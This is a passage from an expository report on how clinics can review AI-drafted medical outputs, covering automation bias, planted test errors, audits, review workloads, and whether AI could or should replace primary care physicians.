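Software can mark the passages most likely to be wrong. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* proposes finding them in transcripts by comparing the output of several speech-recognition models. If one model transcribes a word as "Lamictal", an epilepsy drug, and another as "Lamisil", which treats fungal infections, the software can mark that word for the physician to check. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* explains that some predictive models can also return "I don't know" when a patient differs too much from those in their training data.

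Marking passages for review may make the unmarked text look verified. Suppose the marked passages make up 10% of a note and contain 60% of its errors. A physician who reads only those passages saves most of her reading time but misses at least 40% of the errors. The marks also have to match where the mistakes are, and AMIE's confidence in the Boston study rose whether or not it was right.

Another way to convey doubt is to offer several options instead of one answer. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* with 228 US critical care physicians, who chose treatments for difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The advice came from an existing AI system that often did poorly on cases this complex.

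| What the physician saw | Best treatment chosen |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

Only the difference between the recommended treatment and the options to avoid was statistically clear. That difference is still surprising, because physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen the best treatment just 31.8% of the time. Many adjusted a weak recommendation to a neighbouring dose of fluid or blood-pressure drug. Some physicians given several options were confused, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A list of options therefore doesn't reliably protect physicians from poor advice.

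### Explanations

Explanations of AI advice have not consistently improved performance, although they should help a physician reject bad advice by showing her where the reasoning went wrong. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that tested whether explanations improved performance. Explanations improved it in five studies, had no effect in six, and made it worse in two.

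Explanations make AI advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to the advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how this can pass for success. The AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. As the interface became richer, participants followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Their overall accuracy therefore went from

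0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438 = 62%

to

0.75 × 0.774 + 0.25 × 0.354 = 67%.

Participants using the richer interface were more accurate overall but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. Their accuracy was higher because they agreed with the AI more often in general, and it was usually right. An evaluation that measured only accuracy would therefore favor the richer interface.

Citations can also both help and mislead physicians. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most raters thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not, so checking the sources is worthwhile. But physicians who saw support for a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, links over-reliance to highly reassuring explanations and to time pressure, and a physician with sixty drafts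 to review may face both.

### Planted test errors

Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to test screeners at work. This gives screeners regular feedback and makes targets appear more often. A clinic could do the same by putting a wrong dose into one draft in fifty and telling the physician about it as soon as she signs. The software would have to block the test draft from reaching a patient or pharmacy.

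Errors planted to test physicians need to be believable. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners recognise some of the test images as artificial, and that some show weapons where no terrorist would put them. A tenfold overdose would be the medical equivalent. A draft note that leaves out a patient's fall would be a better test, but it is harder to make because whoever plants the error has to know what the patient said.

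Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a modelling paper, point out that a clinic must also count how often reviewers reject good drafts. Otherwise a physician who rejected everything would look perfect. They use a standard measure of how well someone separates errors from sound work:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of good drafts rejected),

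where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A physician who catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of good drafts has a *d′* of about 1.65. So does one who catches 79% and rejects 20%. The physician who catches more errors is more suspicious, but no better at telling good drafts from bad.

A clinic that plants one error a day would need five months to collect 100 wrong drafts for one physician. Even then, with 100 good drafts for comparison, the margin of error on that physician's *d′* would be about 0.5 either way. The result would also apply only to the kinds of error the clinic planted. No published trial appears to have tested this method on physicians reviewing AI drafts in a working clinic, and the simulations described earlier show only that there is something to measure.

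### Random audits

In a random audit, a second person compares a sample of approved outputs with the recording or the record. Unlike planted errors, an audit can uncover kinds of mistake that nobody anticipated. For example, the Kenyan panel's review of red alerts found widespread under-reliance.

Audits are a poor way to find rare errors, since a small sample can easily contain none of them. They are also slow. Experts who validated summaries for Kambhamettu and colleagues needed 10 to 25 minutes for each summary of about 150 words, so 50 audits at that speed would take between 8 and 21 hours. An AI auditor would take less expert time, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI models that check notes tend to overlook omissions.

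The clinic must also keep the recordings long enough to audit them. If it deletes them at sign-off, as NHS England's guidance allows, the auditor can check the note only against the physician's memory.

### Limits on cases per reviewer

Since 1988, US law has limited how many cervical smears a person may screen. *Cytology Workload Issues*, a Food and Drug Administration presentation (Gutierrez, 2016), gives the limit as 100 slides in no less than eight hours, or one every 4.8 minutes. A slide counts as half when a machine selects the parts to look at, and as one and a half if the screener then has to examine the whole slide.

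A similar rule for AI drafts would at least count checking as work, as *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* argues evaluations of scribes should. But the limit has to be set at the right level. An article in CAP Today argues that the limits for machine-assisted slides are far too high for most screeners, and that faster screening cancels out the accuracy gained from the machine.

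The pace of review seems to matter more than the length of a session. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, a large study of breast screening in clinical practice, readers set their own pace and chose their own breaks, and their accuracy rose the longer they worked. A clinic could therefore let a physician review drafts for an hour without a break, provided it doesn't dictate how many she must finish. It would then need more physicians or have to see fewer patients.

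### Matching the review to the task

No clinic can apply all of these features to every output. *Balancing Innovation and Control* proposes oversight in proportion to the potential harm to patients. Clinics also need to consider how often the software is wrong and whether physicians can detect its errors, because a physician can't prevent even a serious error if she can't see it. *AI Mismatches* (2025) plots how easily people can detect an error against how much effort it takes to correct.

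| Task | Possible harm | Can it be undone? | How often the AI is wrong | Can the reviewer see the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note | Usually small, sometimes a wrong drug or allergy | Until someone acts on it | 5% of drafts had a potentially serious error at Davis | Additions often, omissions rarely |
| Dementia flag | Worry and needless tests, or a late diagnosis | Mostly | Four in five flags false in the earlier example | False flags yes, missed patients no |
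| Statin renewal | Usually small, rarely muscle damage | Usually, if someone notices soon | 2 to 3% of renewals in Utah, for all drugs | Only with current medicines and test results |
| New chest pain | Death | Often not | Depends on the tool, with little evidence from general practice | Not from text alone |

A visit note is well suited to review on the same day, before anyone acts on it, while the physician still remembers the patient. Even then, some errors are hard to spot. A scribe can turn a physician's question into something the patient said, and *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* notes that the result may read quite naturally. Letting the patient read the summary gives the clinic another chance to find both these errors and more obvious ones.

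Clinicians can identify a dementia flag's false alarms when they assess the flagged patients, provided they don't treat the flag as a diagnosis. Finding the patients the software missed requires a separate check. On the figures in the earlier example, assessing 100 random unflagged patients would find fewer than one with dementia. It would take less work to check whether the software had flagged each patient newly diagnosed with dementia, although this would reveal only the missed patients who were eventually diagnosed.

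It is reasonable for a physician to review renewals of statins, which lower cholesterol, after they have gone through. Most renewals change nothing, and a physician who approved sixty in a row would soon stop reading them. Rules can send her the exceptions before renewal, such as a patient who has new muscle pain or takes a drug that interacts with the statin, but only if the software has access to the patient's current medicines. Later review shouldn't extend to every renewal, since the woman on lisinopril needed someone to measure her blood pressure while she was standing.

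A tool's average error rate can mislead, so a clinic that relaxes review because a tool does well overall should keep full review for complicated patients. Sivaraman and colleagues checked their sepsis model against the records of 6,928 patients, and its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the clinicians' actual decisions, but this advantage disappeared in the cases where reasonable treatments varied most.

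A patient with new chest pain needs a clinician straight away. An AI system can take the history, but the delay may harm the patient if its summary waits in a queue for approval, as could have happened in g-AMIE's stomach-pain case. The software should be able to send patients to emergency care without approval, but it should need approval to reassure them, because false reassurance about a heart attack can kill, while an unnecessary trip to hospital wastes an evening.

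### The time budget

Suppose a physician sees 20 patients a day and checks three AI drafts for each, such as a note, a message and a prescription. Those 60 checks take half an hour a day at 30 seconds each, or two hours at two minutes each.

The software may not save enough time to offset the longer check. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a study in which AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds a reply. An extra 20 seconds of checking per reply would cancel that saving.

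Even a large saving can vanish if the clinic fills it. Suppose the 60 documents would take three minutes each to write by hand, or three hours in all. With AI drafts and 30-second checks, the paperwork takes half an hour, and a manager sees two and a half free hours. She books seven more visits of 20 minutes. They take 140 minutes and produce 21 more drafts, which leaves the physician

180 − 140 = 40 minutes

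for 81 drafts, or 30 seconds each. If she wanted to spend two minutes on each, she would finish two hours late. The short check began as an assumption about how much time the software would save, and the schedule has made it compulsory. Had the manager allowed two minutes a draft from the start, she would have found room for only two extra visits.

Hurried editing may already be leaving errors in medical records. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, resident physicians edited hospital-stay summaries drafted by either an AI or a physician. The edited AI drafts were more complete, but raters found slightly more invented or muddled statements in them, mostly minor ones.

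A physician can also divide her time unevenly. If 15 of the 60 drafts would change a medicine, a diagnosis or a test, she can spend two minutes on each of those and 30 seconds on each of the rest, for a total of about 53 minutes. The clinic should sort drafts by what they would change, because a model's confidence is a poor guide to risk.

### What to measure after launch

Before launch, a clinic can run the software without showing anyone its output and compare that output with what clinicians did. After launch, the clinic needs to know how many errors get past the physician, which it can estimate with planted errors or audits.

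The clinic should also find out whether the physician and the software make mistakes on the same patients. If each is wrong in 10% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1%. If they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, both could be wrong in as many as 10%. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes an audit that counts these shared errors, and notes that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. The audit requires cases with an established answer, and the clinic has to repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model.

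An override rate doesn't show whether physicians are correcting the AI's errors, so clinics need to separate justified overrides from unjustified ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. A clinic could have another physician judge a monthly sample of both overrides and accepted advice, since reviewing only overrides would miss over-reliance on the AI.

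Review time is easy to log but hard to interpret without other measures. If the median review of a dose change takes ten seconds, hardly anyone is opening the record. But twenty seconds may be enough for a routine letter, particularly if the physician also catches errors planted to test reviewers.

Finally, the clinic should compare missed errors and patient outcomes, such as emergency visits and late diagnoses, across groups. If patients who need an interpreter make up 5% of the practice, a random audit of 50 notes would include only two or three of theirs. The clinic would have to sample more of their notes to learn whether the scribe works less well for them.

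## Whether replacing physicians is likely or desirable

Nearly all the safeguards described so far need a physician to do the checking, but some companies hope to manage without one. In November 2026 Oura, which makes smart rings that track heart rate and breathing, announced that it planned to buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company (Reuter, 2026, *Oura makes bet on AI in healthcare with $625M Counsel Health buy*). A week later Parduhn (2026), in *AI is coming for primary care*, quoted a wearables executive on the potential for "completely autonomous self-driving doctors".

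### Three claims about replacement

People who say that AI will replace doctors may mean that it will do many of a physician's tasks, that clinics will need fewer physicians for the same number of patients, or that nobody will need a physician at all. Each claim needs different evidence, and many disputes come from confusing them.

AI already does many of physicians' tasks, including writing notes, interviewing patients and recommending prescription renewals. Counsel Health is an example of how clinics might also need fewer physicians. According to Timmerman Report's *Can we ride the GenAI wave without getting subsumed by it* (2026), its AI gathers information and proposes a plan, which a doctor can approve or deny "in a single click". Counsel's doctors see 15 to 20 or more patients an hour, or one every three or four minutes, while a GP with 20-minute appointments sees three an hour.

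That doesn't mean a country could dismiss four-fifths of its GPs, because the number it needs also depends on how much care people seek:

physicians needed = visits × physician minutes per visit ÷ minutes each physician works.

If AI halves the minutes per visit and the number of visits doubles, the country needs as many physicians as before. Demand has plenty of room to grow. By one estimate, a US primary care physician would need nearly 27 hours a day to do everything recommended for her patients. If AI did half of that, she would still have more than 13 hours of work a day. PitchBook, which analyses private investment, expects AI to increase the use of health care for the next five to seven years, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026).

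Counsel still employs physicians. *Introducing a new era of care* (Alagappan, 2026) describes the company's present model as clinically supervised and an "autonomous" one as under development. Muthu Alagappan, Counsel's physician co-founder, hopes to offer visits for less than a dollar. If a physician costs $120 an hour and sees 20 patients an hour, she costs $6 a patient. To cost less than a dollar a patient, she would have to see more than 120 patients an hour, at under 30 seconds each, or leave most of them to the software. It would therefore be hard to offer a one-dollar visit if a physician properly reviewed every case.

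### Why full replacement may be unlikely

The argument against full replacement usually has four premises. Primary care involves physical examinations and procedures, which software can't perform. Many patients arrive with problems that nobody has yet defined. By law, only licensed people who can be held accountable for medical decisions may make them. And patients trust doctors more than software.

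The need for physical examination is the strongest of these premises, but the person who examines the patient doesn't have to be a physician. Trained coordinators operated the device in the smaller AI stethoscope study, and a nurse could measure the standing blood pressure of the woman on lisinopril. Staff would still have to interpret what they found, as the Kenyan clinical officer, who was also not a physician, did when she heard a baby's heart murmur.

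The premise about undefined problems has weakened. In Boston, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one for nine in ten real patients. However, Brodeur and colleagues enrolled only established patients with a single complaint, after clinic staff had decided they didn't need emergency care. An autonomous service would have to recognise emergencies itself and deal with patients who have several complaints and mention the important one last.

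The law seems more likely to delay replacement than to prevent it, because legislators can change licensing and liability rules. Utah and California are already moving in opposite directions. In a *JAMA* article that Axios describes, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors. They want closer oversight, but a licence would also give autonomous AI a lawful way to practise. Emanuel, a bioethicist, told Axios that "there is going to be some displacement, absolutely".

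*Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* reports a survey at one ear, nose and throat clinic, where patients' median confidence in a recommendation was 5 when it came from a doctor and 2 when it came from a language model. It was also 5 for a doctor who used a language model, so these patients apparently objected to having no doctor more than to the AI. But people who have come to see a specialist may value doctors more than people who can't get an appointment.

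Patients' behaviour may differ from what they tell researchers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least monthly. In Boston, patients' attitudes to AI improved after they talked to AMIE. But recruitment was slow, so the researchers raised the payment from $25 to $50, and the patients who agreed to take part may have been unusually open to AI.

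### Forecasts of more capable AI

Any of these answers could soon be out of date. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The group's biggest piece of evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory.

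The group has overestimated the speed of AI progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their earlier scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Most other forecasters underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both superforecasters and AI experts had expected too little over the previous 18 months. A clinic planning for the 2030s should therefore take the possibility seriously without relying on the predicted date.

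PitchBook predicts much slower change. It expects people to stay involved in clinical decisions for five years, while software takes over tasks such as refills and routine laboratory results. Within a decade, it expects regulators to approve systems that make decisions alone in "well-defined, lower-risk scenarios". Both forecasts could be right, because the first is about AI's capabilities and PitchBook's is about what regulators will allow.

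### Whether a physician with AI beats AI alone

An early test gave little support to the assumption, common among people who want to keep a physician in the loop, that a physician with AI does better than AI alone. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

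The researchers ran GPT-4 alone on the six cases three times, with a prompt they had refined. Its advantage over physicians without AI could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points. Twenty-nine of the 50 physicians also had little practice with such models, having hardly used them at all or using them less than once a month.

The same team's trial on treatment decisions, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found a benefit from GPT-4. It raised the physicians' scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Later studies also found that AI helped physicians, but the physicians still didn't outscore the AI.

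| Study | Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Reasoning through difficult written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2025 | The same set of cases, with an AI designed for collaboration | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2026 | Written dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In the 2025 trial, AI alone did not score significantly higher than the physicians who used it. The rows aren't comparable with one another because the scoring differed.

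AI alone has also done well against specialists. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) compared an AI system called CaBot with the experts who had discussed the same cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five internal medicine physicians read the AI and expert discussions without knowing which was which, and identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 attempts. They rated CaBot higher on its diagnoses, justifications, citations and ability to engage the reader.

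The 2026 evidence closest to primary care comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which has since been updated with a randomised trial. Its 100 cases are based on questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. Expert physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do.

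In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of these cases. They handled two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those the leading models produced alone. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and they left out many of its good recommendations.

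If physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. Each contributed useful actions that the other had missed. Physicians and GPT-5.4 together can therefore do better than either alone, but the physicians didn't achieve this in practice.

The scoring may have exaggerated the physicians' disadvantage. An automated grader counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, and many of the omissions involved follow-up or advice to the patient. A physician might do these things without writing them down. But the researchers gave the models and the physicians nearly the same instructions, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

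Reviews of other experiments had similar results. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them in medicine. People with AI beat people without it in 85% of studies, but on average did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' review of 52 health-care studies, in which teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

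Physicians can do better than AI alone by revising its drafts. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care for medical validity. An estimated 85.4% of ratings were 4 or higher when a physician had revised an AI draft, compared with 64.6% for physicians alone and 53.3% for AI alone. The study used invented scenarios at one centre, but the task is closer to a difficult conversation than to an exam question.

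### What a written case leaves out

In most of these comparisons, somebody had already done part of the physician's work. Clinicians had selected and summarised the history, examination and test results in the cases that Goh and colleagues used. The researchers replaced the name of one telltale skin sign with "purple, red, lacy rash", which hides the medical term but still shows that somebody examined the skin and thought the rash worth recording. Goh and colleagues warn against treating their results as support for diagnosis without a physician.

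A written case about the woman on lisinopril would include her dizziness, her fall and the drop in her blood pressure when she stands, and a good model should then advise against a higher dose. But in the clinic, someone first has to ask about falls and think to measure her blood pressure while she stands.

Bean and colleagues tested how well chatbots work when ordinary people supply the medical information. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide where to seek care. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would. The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but about 69% of the time in conversations with participants. Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers, significantly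 less often than the other participants.

About 26 percentage points of the loss occurred before the chatbot gave a useful answer, partly because people left out information, as they did in the opening messages of 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read. Another 34 points were lost because people didn't pick out or pass on the relevant condition. An AI that treated patients itself would avoid much of the 34-point loss, but it would still depend on what patients told it.

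The models in this study were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now old, and the participants were describing invented illnesses rather than their own. A system that interviews patients can recover much of what they leave out, as AMIE did in Boston. But a patient can't report a heart murmur, or a drop in blood pressure she hasn't noticed. Tests with simulated patients may not reveal the problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated participants scored higher, and their scores were only weakly related to those of real people.

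Wu and colleagues also found that every model's performance declined when they changed details of a case that should not have affected the advice. Patients supply many such details in ordinary conversation.

### Why replacement might be undesirable

Some objections to replacement, such as the loss of accountability, would apply even if AI were as good as a physician. Software has no licence that can be revoked, and a harmed patient may want an explanation from the person who made the decision. But a physician can be accountable for a service without seeing every patient, much as a medical director is. This objection therefore supports having a responsible physician in each organisation, but not necessarily in each consultation.

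Another concerns the patient's values. More lisinopril might lower the woman's risk of a stroke and raise her risk of a fall, and she may care most about staying in her own home. A physician can help her decide, but so can an AI that asks what matters to her and has more time to listen. But a system might make these choices the same way for everyone, without telling patients they had a choice. A benchmark may not reveal this. The experts in Wu and colleagues' study considered only medical harm, so a model could score well while recommending tests that a patient can't afford.

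Continuity with a known doctor has the most evidence behind it. *Continuity of care with doctors* (Pereira Gray et al., 2018) reviewed 22 studies, 18 of which found significantly lower mortality among patients who kept seeing the same doctor. *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality, acute hospitalisation, and use of out-of-hours care* (Sandvik et al., 2022) analysed records of about 4.5 million Norwegians. Patients who had kept the same GP for more than 15 years had 25% lower odds of dying and 28% lower odds of an emergency hospital admission than those who had had their GP for one year.

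These studies don't prove that continuity saves lives. Someone who becomes seriously ill may move nearer to family and change doctors, which would make long relationships look protective. Statistical adjustment can reduce this problem but may not remove it.

The studies also don't establish why continuity might help. If the benefit comes from knowing the patient's history, an AI with a complete record could provide it, and patients wouldn't lose it when a doctor retired. If patients are more willing to tell a familiar person about their drinking, or if a doctor tries harder for someone she has known for years, AI might not provide the same benefit. None of these studies compared a long relationship with a doctor to repeated use of the same AI.

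In OpenNotes' *Resuscitating primary care*, two primary care doctors and two patients with histories of serious illness propose a partnership of patient, doctor and AI health coach, with the AI supplementing the doctor. They reject replacing doctors entirely but also doubt that more money and more clinicians alone would be enough.

A physician can also independently check for errors that a model repeats across patients. Suppose 10,000 patients take a dangerous combination of drugs. If each has a different physician, and each physician has a 30% chance of missing the danger, about 7,000 patients get a warning. If one model treats them all and always misses the danger, no patients get a warning. Correcting the model would protect everyone at once, but someone has to discover the error first.

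The independent check needn't be human. Wu and colleagues found that models did 2.6 percentage points better on average when they reviewed the work of a different company's model than when they reviewed their own. Models can still share errors, and so can physicians who learned from the same software.

Finally, clinics need a way to treat patients when their systems fail. Suppose a physician can see 20 patients a day without AI and 100 with it. If the software fails one morning, 80 patients go without care, and the clinic can't hire four more physicians that day to see them. A clinic with no physician would have to turn away all 100. A second AI supplier would help if the first one failed, but not if the clinic lost its internet connection.

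### What a far more accurate AI would change

Imagine an AI that makes a serious error in one decision in 10,000. A physician reviews every decision, catches half of these errors, and introduces an equally serious error into one correct decision in 1,000. By the formula used earlier, the error rate after review is

0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.001 = 0.00105,

or about ten times what it was without her. Routine review would then harm patients, and nobody could justify it on the ground that a physician with AI does better than AI alone. The premise about undefined problems would also fail, provided the AI stayed this accurate when it had to obtain the information itself. Trust and the law would probably adapt, though perhaps slowly.

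Patients would still need physical examinations, because even a perfect decision depends on what someone has measured. They would also still need an accountable person and attention to what they want. An independent check would matter less as shared errors became rarer, but one consistent mistake could still affect a great many people. A fallback would matter more, since clinics would probably keep fewer physicians once they trusted the software. Whether continuity would still benefit patients depends on where that benefit comes from.

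The remaining reasons support keeping enough people to examine patients, take responsibility for the service and treat urgent cases during an outage, but none requires a physician to review every case. Meeting these needs could take far fewer physicians than there are today.

### The case for patients who have no doctor

The best argument for replacing physicians is based on the care people actually get. In 2024 the Association of American Medical Colleges projected a US shortage of 20,200 to 40,400 primary care physicians by 2036. According to Timmerman Report, Alagappan starts from the premise that 100 million Americans have no relationship with a doctor, so they lose nothing if software can't provide one. Doctronic's founders, quoted by Axios, argue that the greatest risk is continuing to rely on a system that "cannot meet current or future demand".

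Human clinicians also make many mistakes. In Penda's clinics, raters found treatment errors in more than half of visits without AI, although the clinicians there weren't physicians. Rejecting software for an error rate that patients already accept from people would be inconsistent.

Wu and colleagues put numbers on the alternative of no care. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with 2.9 to 24.6% for the models' advice. For 1,000 such patients who would otherwise go untreated, following even the worst model would put

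370 − 246 = 124

fewer at risk of severe harm. This assumes that the patients could act on the advice. An AI can recommend a blood test, but someone has to take the blood, and a patient without a doctor may have nowhere to go. The cases also came from patients who did have a physician, who had already written up the problem.

*A Vision for Healthcare AI in America*, an essay by Caliri and Kennedy on an investor's blog, argues that the technology has been ready since AI passed the first part of the US medical licensing exam. Passing an exam is poor evidence for letting AI treat people. In the study by Bean and colleagues, even when a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions on a topic correctly, sometimes fewer than 20% of the people using it reached the correct answer.

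Savings are uncertain too, because cheap visits don't guarantee lower health care spending overall. PitchBook expects AI to increase medical costs by a cumulative $5.9 trillion by the late 2030s, because it will lead to more diagnoses and more demand for services. Some of this would pay for care that people need and now go without.

A shortage of doctors justifies offering AI to people who can't see one, but not taking doctors away from people who can. An insurer might still use a cheap AI service as a reason to do the latter. AI can also extend the reach of clinicians with less training, as in the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, which raised no safety concerns but did not establish a benefit to patients.

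### Autonomy for narrow tasks

Software could act alone on some tasks and leave the rest to clinicians, a middle option between replacing physicians and having them review everything. Utah intends to allow this for prescription renewals. The radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the scans it is confident about and that clinicians read the others, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. In a study by his team, an AI outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists on one measure of accuracy, but giving the radiologists its advice did not improve their average performance. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the radiologists gave the advice too little weight.

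Suppose an AI handles 1,000 requests and gets 50 wrong. It acts alone on the 700 it is most confident about, which contain 7 of the errors. A physician reviews the other 300, with time to read them properly, and catches half of the 43 errors there, so about 29 errors in total reach patients. If she instead reviewed all 1,000 and caught 35% of the errors, the highest catch rate for any planted error in Biro's simulation, about 33 would reach patients. In this example, dividing the work is slightly safer and requires less than a third as many reviews.

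The result depends on whether the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy. If its errors were spread evenly across requests, the 700 requests would contain 35 of them. The physician would catch half of the 15 in her share, and about 43 errors in total would reach patients. AMIE's confidence in Boston did not indicate whether it was right, so a clinic should test how well the software's confidence tracks its accuracy before using it to select cases.

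When software takes over easy tasks, it saves a smaller share of physician time than the share of tasks it removes. If 60% of a physician's visits take 10 minutes and the other 40% take 25, software that handles all the short ones removes 60% of her visits but only 37.5% of her consultation time. Each remaining visit takes 25 minutes, so if her manager kept her at 20 patients a day, she would have more than eight hours of difficult consultations.

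Narrow tasks also tend to widen once a patient starts talking. If the woman renewing her lisinopril mentions her fall, the service must detect that the request is no longer routine and pass her to a clinician, which works only if one is available.
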